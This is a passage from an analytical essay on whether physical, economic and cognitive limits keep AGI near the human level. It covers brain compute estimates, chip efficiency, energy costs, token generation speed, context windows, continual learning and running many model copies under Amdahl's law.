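- He counted neurons and synapses and estimated how much computation each performs.
- He took brain regions whose tasks are fairly well understood and asked how much computation a machine needs for the same tasks.
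- He used the brain's energy consumption and Landauer's principle to find an upper limit.
- He compared communication within the brain to the movement of data within a computer.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reports that estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance range from about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

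Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the true figure is near the top of the range, at 10^20 to 10^21. They cite a 2021 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of a single neuron. They also object to counting computation only when a neuron fires, which happens about once per second on average. A neuron processes its inputs even when it isn't firing, and it can fire about 100 times per second. Together, these corrections raise the low estimates by about five orders of magnitude.

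Landauer's principle is a reason for caution about the top figure of 10^21 FLOP per second. A brain running at that rate on 20 watts could erase only about seven bits per FLOP, whereas even a pared-down circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers switches around 30 transistors. The brain therefore cannot be doing that much arithmetic in the way a chip does. Imitating a brain on a chip might still take 10^21 FLOP per second, but an AGI may not need to imitate one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this, and think it 80 percent likely that an AGI's needs fall within four orders of magnitude of the brain's computation.

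This uncertainty also applies to the brain's energy efficiency. The brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100 if it performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and 35 million times as efficient if it performs 10^21.

### How far ordinary chips can improve

An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so each FLOP uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, which is 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But a chip switches thousands of transistors for each FLOP, and most of those switches discard information. If a tenth of the transistors switch on each clock cycle, which is typical, each switch uses about 17,000 times the minimum.

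*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* made a similar count for an older processor, using the extreme assumption that every transistor discards a bit in each computation. If efficiency had kept doubling every 1.57 years, its historical pace, that gap would have closed in less than 18 years. Efficiency has grown more slowly since 2000.

Ho and colleagues estimate how much further ordinary chips could go. They model the energy used by one FLOP as

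*E* = *QN* + *CLNV*²

The first term is the energy lost in switching transistors, where *N* is the number of switches per FLOP and *Q* is the heat from each switch. The second is the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which depends on the wires' capacitance per metre *C*, their average length *L* and the voltage *V*. The model assumes one charged wire per switch. Wires probably account for most of the energy current chips use.

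Each of these quantities has a practical minimum. If *Q* were as low as Landauer's bound, random heat would keep corrupting the stored bits, so reliable transistors need perhaps 10 to 100 times that much. Very low voltages also cause errors, and correcting them would cancel the savings. Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for the best achievable value of each quantity and sampled from those ranges many times. Their central estimate is that ordinary chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach that level in about 21 years.

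A FLOP would then still use about a million times the Landauer minimum energy for erasing one bit. The estimate is a forecast for one technology and leaves out reversible, optical and analogue computers, so it is not a limit on all machines.

### Whether finite hardware keeps an AGI near the human level

The physical limits give little reason to think that an AGI must stay near the human level. They restrict how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support, but an AGI can use far more of both than a brain can.

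The shared-limits argument is stronger when applied to efficiency. If the brain performs 10^21 operations per second, each one uses only about seven times Landauer's minimum energy, and evolution has left little room for improvement. If it performs 10^15, each operation uses about seven million times the minimum. But even a perfectly efficient brain would run on only 20 watts, so a far less efficient machine could do more in total by using more power.

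These numbers support Yampolskiy's reply to Walsh that physical limits on intelligence may be too remote to matter in practice, but they don't show that machines will get anywhere near those limits. More computation also does not translate directly into more ability, since most breakthroughs have come from more efficient search, as Genewein and colleagues note. The physical bounds leave a lot of room for improvement, but how much of it an AGI could use depends on its software and on how much hardware its developers can obtain.

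### Chips, money and electricity

Genewein and colleagues break the recent growth of computing for AI into three parts. The computation a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and spending on hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train a model to a given standard by about a factor of three each year. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Another decade of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

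Better hardware accounts for the smallest part of this growth. Over ten years, growth of 1.5 times a year gives a 58-fold gain, while spending that grows 2.5 times a year rises about 9,500-fold, a rate no industry can keep up for long.

Electricity sets a similar limit. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while chip efficiency has grown only about 1.3-fold. If both trends continued and training runs did not get longer, their power demand would roughly triple every year. Starting from one gigawatt, the largest runs would need more than the world's present average electricity generation of about 3,500 gigawatts within eight years. The trend must end well before then, while chips are still far from Landauer's bound.

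Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of this decade, and cite investment in power generation and gigawatt-scale data centres as evidence. A gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power about 700,000 H100s in their servers, before allowing for cooling. Together these could perform about 7 × 10^20 FLOP per second, which equals 700,000 brains by the lowest estimate of the brain's computation and less than one by the highest.

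The cost of running an AGI also depends heavily on how much computation it needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that a system needing 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. They expect hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-effective within 15 years, and put the chance of running an AGI for less than $25 an hour by 2043 at 16 percent. But a system needing only 10^15 FLOP per second would have cost about $2.50 an hour in 2023.

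Their argument is about whether AGI will be cheap enough to do nearly all human work, and they explicitly treat an expensive superhuman AGI as easier to achieve. A government or company might pay a million dollars an hour for a system that could do what no person can. High costs would limit how many such systems could run and what they were used for, but would not keep each system's abilities near the human level.

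At present, chips cost much more than the electricity they use. Ho and colleagues reported that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, compared with about $3,000 for five years of electricity. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would set the minimum cost. Even at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, running 10^21 FLOP per second would use about $350 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the electricity would cost a small fraction of a cent an hour. If AGI needs as much computation as the highest estimates suggest, ordinary chips might never make it cheaper than human labour.

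Chip supply is another constraint. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that manufacturers could easily make 100,000 silicon wafers for AGI, but that a billion would be nearly impossible. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could shut down most of the world's AI chip production, through war or sanctions. Processors also need fast memory. As models grow, chips can spend more time moving data than calculating, so extra processors add little unless memory and the connections between chips improve too.

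Progress in chip design is also getting harder. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. AI might reverse this trend if it could do the research itself, but it would still have to wait for experiments and new factories.

Better algorithms can partly make up for shortages of hardware. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. But this estimate applies to things that AI can already do, and more capable systems may need much more computation. Firms may also spend the savings on further research instead of on running more models.

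These economic limits are much closer than the physical ones and the most likely to constrain AGI over the next decade or two. They could delay an AGI, make it expensive or keep it scarce. They are also easier to change than the physical limits, since a firm can build a power station or write a more efficient program.

### What a running model depends on

An AGI would depend on its hardware in ways that a person does not. Genewein and colleagues list the ability to move between computers as an advantage of AI, but a large model can move only to a computer that can run it. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. These chips also need fast connections to one another, which rules out most of the world's computers.

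The chips need constant power and cooling. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and chips must slow down or switch off if the cooling fails. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If they last five years on average, a site with 700,000 of them has to replace nearly 400 a day. For now, people must make, deliver and install the replacements.

A brain runs on the energy in ordinary food, repairs much of its own damage, and works almost anywhere a person can live. It needs far less support than an AGI's hardware, so in this respect people are less limited than programs. But a program can survive an interruption that would kill a person, because its operator can restart it from a backup on other machines.

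The developer can shut down a running model, the data centre's owner can cut off the model's access to the chips, and the electricity company can disconnect the site. A government can order any of them to act. But shutting down one data centre does not stop copies running in another, and an operator who depends on the model for income or security may be reluctant to switch it off.

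## Sequential processing and working memory

The first limit in the shared-limits argument is that deliberate human thought mostly runs one step at a time. Language models also work in sequence, generating text one token at a time. A data centre can do far more arithmetic than a brain and still be slow at a task whose steps have to follow one another. How language models compare with people depends on how long each step takes and how much information they can hold between steps.

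### The psychological refractory period

Psychologists measure the human limit by giving people two simple tasks in quick succession. For example, a participant hears a tone and then sees a picture, and presses a key to classify each. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the picture. People answer both at their normal speed when the gap is long. As the gap gets shorter, they still answer the first at about the normal speed but take longer to answer the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Otermans, Parton and Szameitat (2021), in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, note that it appears in many kinds of tasks, even when people speak one answer and give the other by hand.

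The usual explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the stimulus, selecting a response and carrying it out. People can perceive one stimulus while responding to another, but they seem to select only one response at a time, so the second task has to wait. Researchers disagree about why. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (Hirsch, Koch and Strobach, 2025) describes one prominent model in which the bottleneck is structural, meaning that the brain cannot select two responses at once. On the rival account, people queue the tasks as a strategy because this gives better results. Working on both at once might lead them to attach the right response to the wrong stimulus.

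Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, tracked how the brain queues two tasks. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and their scanner took an image every 199 milliseconds, about ten times as fast as standard methods. In one task, the 26 participants heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching position. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed the matching button. Either task alone took about 1.07 seconds. Participants responded to the second stimulus just as quickly when it came 1.5 seconds after the first, but took 1.61 seconds when it came 0.3 seconds after. Their first response slowed by only about 0.03 seconds at the shorter interval.

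With the short gap, people therefore took about 1.9 seconds to finish both tasks, counted from the first stimulus. Doing both fully in parallel would have taken about 1.4 seconds, and finishing one before starting the other would have taken about 2.1. The brain images match this partial overlap. Early sensory areas processed the sound and the colour largely in parallel, while a network of frontal and parietal areas that is active in many demanding tasks processed them one after the other.

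Yue and colleagues reject the strategic account because earlier experiments found the same queue even when working in parallel was more efficient and the experimenters paid people to do it. But the queue is not perfectly strict, because some work on the second response can begin before people have selected the first. Hirsch and colleagues describe experiments in which people did worse on the first task when the second called for a conflicting response, such as pressing a left key and then saying "right".

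Neither account gives a reason to expect the same bottleneck in a program. If the bottleneck is structural, it comes from how brains are built. If it is a strategy, it keeps two tasks from interfering with each other in one mind, and an operator can avoid that interference by giving each task to a separate copy of the program.

### The estimate of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on information at a rate of only about 10 bits per second. A bit in this sense is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a text at 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

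2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The last factor is small because English is predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. But a reader can often guess the next letter from the ones before it, which lowers the average to about one bit. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both authors, Meister restates the result as a choice among the roughly 1,000 different strings of letters a typist can produce in the next second, which takes about 10 bits.

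Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record from 2018) | 17.7 |
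| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The Rubik's cube figure shows that slow fingers are not the only reason typists are slow. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so a player who memorises one takes in 65 bits. The record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, before the timed turning began, which gives 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement.

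Some entries in the table are several times higher than 10 bits per second, partly because the result depends on which differences count as information. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) puts speech at about 39 bits per second counted by sounds and about 13 counted by words. The estimate of 10 is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude, which is enough for Zheng and Meister's purpose because they compare it with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses collect.

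The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published an objection in 2025. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises it as saying that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks and called the argument for it "pretty airtight".

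In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) points out that every measurement comes from behaviour, so none rules out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that people never express. Jiang treats the size of that stream as an open question, but Zheng and Meister doubt that it is large. They predict that a person with a high-capacity brain implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and could use a telephone instead of the implant.

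Nobody knows why conscious thought is so slow. A single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person, so slow neurons cannot be the explanation. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining many at once would be a great advantage. They suggest that the earliest nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can follow only one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited that design. Meister told Scientific American that if people had 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the discrepancy between the rates of sensory input and thought would be much smaller.

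The research strongly supports the claim that sequential thought limits people. But if that limit comes from the brain's history or wiring, it is weak evidence for a similar limit in programs, whose speed depends on their own design and hardware.

### Why a language model writes one token at a time

A language model can read a prompt quickly because all the tokens are available at the start and the chip can process them in parallel. Writing is slower because the model cannot begin the tenth token until it has chosen the ninth.

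To produce a token, the chip also has to read the model's active weights from memory. The active weights are the ones the model uses for that token. In some models this means all of them, while others divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups at a time. If one stream of text needs a full reading of the active weights for every token, its speed cannot exceed

tokens per second = memory speed / (active weights × bytes per weight)

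Nvidia's B200 chip reads 8 terabytes per second from memory. If it must read all of a model's 100 billion active weights, at one byte each, for every token, it can generate at most 8 × 10^12 / 10^11 = 80 tokens per second, or one every 12.5 milliseconds.

Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so generating 80 tokens per second requires about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second. This is less than two percent of what such a chip can do, so arithmetic does not limit the speed. Operators use the spare capacity to serve many people at once, because one reading of the weights can produce the next token for every conversation in a group. Grouping conversations raises total throughput but does not make any single reply faster.

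An operator can speed up a single reply by dividing the model's weights among several chips, so that each chip reads only its own share. The chips must then exchange results at every layer, which also takes time. The table assumes, for illustration, that these exchanges add one millisecond per token.

| Chips | Time to read the weights | Limit from reading alone | Limit with exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
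| 1 | 12.5 ms | 80 tokens/s | 80 tokens/s |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 640 tokens/s | About 390 tokens/s |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 5,120 tokens/s | About 840 tokens/s |

Going from one chip to eight makes the reply almost five times as fast, but going from eight to 64 only about doubles the speed. By then the exchanges are the main limit on speed, and adding more chips could never bring the model above 1,000 tokens per second.

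Faster memory also helps. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate that stores weights on the processor itself and, according to the company, reads them at 21 petabytes per second, over 2,600 times the speed in the example. Each processor holds only 44 gigabytes, so the model in the example would need three. Reading the model's weights would take about five millionths of a second, so other delays would limit its speed.

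Software can get around part of the limit too. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights. If it accepts three, it advances by at least three tokens in the time it normally needs for one. The method often doubles or triples the speed, and it works best when the text is easy to predict.

### Machine speed compared with speech and reading

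Measured speeds far exceed the one-chip limit in the example. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens per second for one user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras hardware, and 1,038 on Nvidia's. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that it said could produce more than 1,000 tokens per second. Services that run the largest models are usually much slower, often between 50 and 200 tokens per second.

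People are slower still. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for spoken instruction, and Xie and Alanwar give 238 as the usual speed for reading non-fiction. Listeners can follow speech somewhat faster than the recommended pace. *CAPQ-FAST* (2026), a paper on speeding up recordings, cites an estimate of about 275 words a minute for the part of memory that handles speech sounds, and reports that comprehension suffers most once playback passes about twice the normal speed. The table converts these figures to tokens at three quarters of a word per token, a common average for English.

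| | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 120 | 2.7 |
| Spoken instruction | 160 | 3.6 |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 |
| Estimated capacity for following speech | 275 | 6.1 |
| The model in the example, on one chip | 3,600 | 80 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | More than 45,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras hardware | About 113,000 | 2,522 |

Even the model limited to 80 tokens per second writes about 15 times as fast as a person reads and 30 times as fast as an expert types. Zheng and Meister's method gives a similar ratio between the model and the typist. A token of about four characters carries roughly four bits, so the model writes about 320 bits per second, compared with the typist's 10.

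These ratios compare rates of text production, which are only a rough guide to the speed of thought. A model may write 30,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes more than six minutes at 80 tokens per second, and would then be slower than an expert who might see the same answer at a glance. The machine's advantage is greatest when it and a person need about the same number of steps, as in drafting a long report or reworking a large program.

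### Problems whose steps depend on one another

Some problems are inherently serial. They need many steps in sequence on any machine, because each step needs the result of the one before. Adding a million numbers can be split up, although it looks sequential. A million processors could add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs, and finish after 20 rounds.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on many important AI tasks requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. These tasks include some mathematical reasoning, simulating physical systems and making decisions that build on earlier ones. They compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may need as much total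 work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

They make this precise with circuits built from simple gates. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen in sequence. For inputs of size *N*, the definitions are:

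- A problem is in TC0 if circuits of constant depth can solve it, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of *N*.
- It is in TC if the depth may also grow, but no faster than a fixed power of log *N*.
- It is inherently serial if it lies outside TC.

The logarithm keeps the depth of a TC circuit small. For a million inputs, log₂ *N* is about 20 and its square is about 400. Liu and colleagues assume that some problems ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time (the class P) lie outside TC. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it.

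Their simplest example is Rule 110, which starts from a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. A fixed rule with eight cases determines each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. The system can simulate any computer program, so in general there is no known way to find row 1,000 without working through something like the 999 rows before it. Particles that bounce off one another raise the same difficulty, because engineers can in principle arrange collisions that carry out any computation.

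A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has a fixed number of layers, however long the problem, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Earlier research showed that in a single pass, a fixed-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC0. If inherently serial problems lie outside TC0, as is usually assumed, then no transformer can solve every case of such a problem in one pass. A shallow network could compensate with extra width, but it might need exponentially more weights.

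A chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back while solving a problem, removes this restriction. For Rule 110, the model can write the second row, read it, write the third, and continue. Every token requires another pass through all the layers, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence.

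Repetition does not always have this effect. Diffusion models produce images or text by refining a rough version many times, and some developers use them to generate many tokens at once. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a TC0 network stays within TC0, however many rounds of refinement it performs. If the proof applies to real systems, replacing token-by-token generation with diffusion would make models faster but less capable on serial problems.

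The paper states several limits to its argument. The argument concerns worst cases, so a parallel method may still solve most cases in practice. An approximate answer may be good enough and need far fewer sequential steps. For problems harder than P, the total amount of computation is usually a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in sequence. The argument therefore shows that some tasks need long chains of steps, but not how many useful tasks do.

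Inherently serial problems limit both people and programs, and a faster machine solves them sooner by completing each step in less time. Under Amdahl's law, the sequential part of a job limits the gain from extra processors, which makes the speed of each step especially valuable. A neuron can fire about 100 times per second. The model in the example produces 80 tokens per second, so if it has 100 layers, it completes 8,000 layers in sequence each second.

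A model can do much better by writing an ordinary program for the serial part. Computing 1,000 rows of Rule 110, each 1,000 cells wide, takes a million updates. A person doing one update per second would need over 11 days, while a standard processor would take a few thousandths of a second. People can write such programs too, so the difference between human and machine thought matters most for reasoning that nobody knows how to turn into a short program.

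### Working memory and context windows

A long chain of reasoning also needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, and people can hold very little in mind at once. *Artificial Stupidity* cites George Miller's estimate of seven items, plus or minus two. Later work by the psychologist Nelson Cowan suggests about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. Grouping helps people remember much more. Xie and Alanwar mention that chess masters remember positions as familiar clusters of pieces, which novices have not learned to see.

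Holding items in mind also competes with other mental work. Otermans and colleagues asked 30 participants to remember five, six or seven letters, then gave them either single tasks or overlapping pairs like those used to measure the refractory period. They recalled fewer letters after the pairs than after single tasks. Coordinating two tasks seems to use the same attention that keeps letters in memory.

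A language model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Several commercial models of 2025 and 2026 accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A person reading 238 words a minute would need more than 52 hours to read that much, and would remember only a small part of it word for word.

A context window is only partly like human working memory. It also resembles a pile of documents on a desk, where a person can look things up. The model has an advantage over that person because it can consult any part of the text while producing each token, whereas the person has to find the right page and reread it.

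### What a long context costs

Memory also limits the context window. For each token a model processes, every layer computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to calculate which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to pass on their information. The system stores both lists in a key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again.

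Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each of these contains 128 numbers of two bytes. One token therefore takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about a third of a megabyte, although the token itself may be a word of five letters. The model's full context of 131,072 tokens needs 43 gigabytes. A million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes, several times as much as the model's weights at one byte each.

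The cache also slows writing, because the chip has to read it for every new token along with the weights. Suppose the model with 100 gigabytes of active weights had a 328-gigabyte cache. At 8 terabytes per second, reading both would take 53.5 milliseconds, and the limit would fall from 80 tokens per second to about 19. Serving many people at once does not spread this extra reading among them, since each conversation has its own cache.

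Reading a long prompt also takes a lot of computation. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a prompt 100 times as long requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons. Designers have found ways to reduce both computation and memory use. Some layers compare each token with only a limited number of recent ones, and other designs compress the keys and values. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its DeepSeek-V2 model needed 93 percent less cache than its predecessor. These methods make longer contexts practical, but a compressed or partial record may lose details that turn out to matter.

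### How accuracy falls with length

A model that accepts a million tokens does not necessarily use them well. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested models by hiding one fact in a long text and asking a question that shared no important words with it. If the fact was that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, the question might be which character has been to Dresden, so the model had to know that the opera house is in Dresden. All the models accepted at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens most scored less than half what they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent.

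Language models do worse on long inputs partly because they have trouble finding the right passage, but length also hurts performance on its own. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du et al., 2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and questions about a text. Even when the models could repeat all the relevant information perfectly, their performance dropped by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the input grew. It still dropped when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that 18 models became less reliable as inputs grew, even on very simple tasks such as copying a series of repeated words.

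Newer models do better. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on a test of finding a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, had scored 18.5 percent. These are the developer's own figures, and they measure retrieval, which is easier than reasoning over a long text. Still, the rapid gain suggests that the weaknesses found in 2025 came largely from how developers had built and trained those models.

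Even the weaker results show a large advantage over people in raw capacity. Nobody can read 32,000 tokens (around 24,000 words) once, quickly, and then answer detailed questions about them with near-perfect accuracy. But a careful person with time to reread and take notes may be more reliable than a model, and long projects depend on that reliability because an agent that overlooks one instruction in a million tokens can spoil hours of otherwise good work.

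### Learning after training

People keep much of what they learn on a job, but most language models in use do not, because their weights stay fixed after training. A model can pick up a new rule or a user's preferences from the text in its context window, but it loses them once that text is gone. Developers often let a system save notes in files and search them later. This works well for facts and instructions but less well for skills, just as written advice alone does not teach anyone to play the piano.

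An operator can also continue training the weights on new material, but this tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71 percent with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. With their own method, which updates only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts, the model learned just as much and its score fell by 11 percent.

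Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write study notes from a passage and update its weights on them. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without access to the text, rose from 32.7 to 47.0 percent. But when the model learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones declined. Both experiments used fairly small models, and the short factual material was far from what an employee learns in a year.

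For now, most of a model's lasting learning happens when a developer trains a new version, which usually takes months. People also learn from much less material. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, at most a thousandth of the text used to train a large language model.

A person could memorise far less in a lifetime than GPT-3 processed in training. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. By the same measure, GPT-3 processed about 150 gigabytes (some 300 billion tokens), although it did not retain all of it.

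Learning from experience is still the clearest case where current models are more limited than people. A new employee gradually learns which colleagues to ask and which written procedures nobody follows, but a model with fixed weights has to reconstruct such knowledge from its notes each time. No known law of physics or computation requires this limitation. The smaller losses that Lin and colleagues achieved suggest that better training methods could reduce the gap, but nobody has yet shown that such methods work over months of varied experience.

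## Many copies working in parallel

If one copy of a model is too slow for a job, its operator can start more. The nearest human equivalent is hiring, but a new employee has to learn the job first, whereas a new copy starts with all the skills of the original. Extra copies help most with work that divides easily among many workers, and some work hardly divides at all.

### Copying, pausing and merging

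Copies of a model share the same weights, so one running copy differs from another only in the text in its context window and any notes it has saved. A context of 131,072 tokens takes up about half a megabyte of text, and any machine that holds the same weights can rebuild the key-value cache from it. An operator can therefore have one copy study a project and then start a hundred more from that point. A hundred new employees would each have to read the project's records, which would take more than 5,000 hours in total if the records ran to a million tokens.

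The operator can also save a copy's state, switch the copy off, and resume it weeks later with nothing forgotten. After a mistake, the operator can restore the copy to an earlier state. Genewein and colleagues give the example of suspending an AI during a long space voyage.

Merging what different copies have learned is harder. They can share written notes, but each note takes up space in the context window of every copy that reads it. They can also share changes to their weights. In training, each of *K* copies works through different data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight to reduce the copy's errors. The system averages the gradients and updates every copy in the same way:

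new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_*K*) / *K*

Here *g*₁ is the first copy's gradient, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the change. The copies stay identical, and each learns from all the others' data. Developers already train large models this way on thousands of chips. People have no equivalent, which is the communication limit Griffiths describes.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that an operator could train one copy as a specialist on many lifetimes of recorded experience, then run as many copies of it as the work requires. But sharing updates between copies requires fast connections, since a gradient for a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per number. Sharing updates also does not prevent catastrophic forgetting. Copies that have trained separately for a long time may be hard to combine, because averaging their weights can damage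 what each has learned.

### How many copies one data centre could run

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so any estimate of how many copies existing hardware could run depends on assumptions. This one uses the following:

- The data centre has 700,000 H100 chips, about as many as a gigawatt can power. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes per second.
- The model has a trillion weights at one byte each and uses 100 billion of them for each token.
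- Sixteen chips share one set of weights.
- Each copy needs 10 gigabytes for its key-value cache, enough for about 30,000 tokens at the rate of Llama 3.1 70B.

Sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 1,000, which leaves 280 for caches, enough for 28 copies at 10 gigabytes each. The data centre has 43,750 such groups of chips, so it could run about 1.2 million copies at once. A chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, which it must do for each token, so each copy could write at most about 42 tokens per second. The arithmetic would use less than two percent of the chips' computing capacity, so memory is the binding limit.

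The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 64 chips shared each set of weights, more memory would be free for caches and the data centre could run about 4.5 million copies. If 16 chips shared the weights but each copy needed 100 gigabytes for a longer context, the data centre could run only 87,500. The estimate also ignores the time chips spend exchanging results and reading prompts, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

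Even 87,500 copies would outnumber the tens of thousands of experts that Genewein and colleagues use as their standard for superintelligence. But an AGI is only about as capable as a typical person, so the copies would not amount to a team of experts. Genewein and colleagues also calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, then for every copy running today, operators could run more copies than there are people on Earth. That depends on the supply of chips and on whether better models need much more computation.

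### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, based on a point that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967, is simple to derive. Suppose one copy finishes a task in one unit of time, and a fraction *s* of that time goes on steps that must happen in sequence. With *N* copies, the sequential part still takes *s*. The rest takes (1 − *s*)/*N* if it divides evenly. The copies therefore finish the task faster than one copy by a factor of

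speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/*s*. If 5 percent of the task is sequential, 1,000 copies finish it 1/(0.05 + 0.00095) ≈ 19.6 times faster than one copy, and adding more copies cannot raise the speedup above 20 times. The table applies this to a task that takes one copy 100 hours.

| Copies | Hours to finish | Speedup | Copy-hours if every copy stays on until the end |
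|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 145 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 595 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 5,095 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 20.0 | About 5 million |

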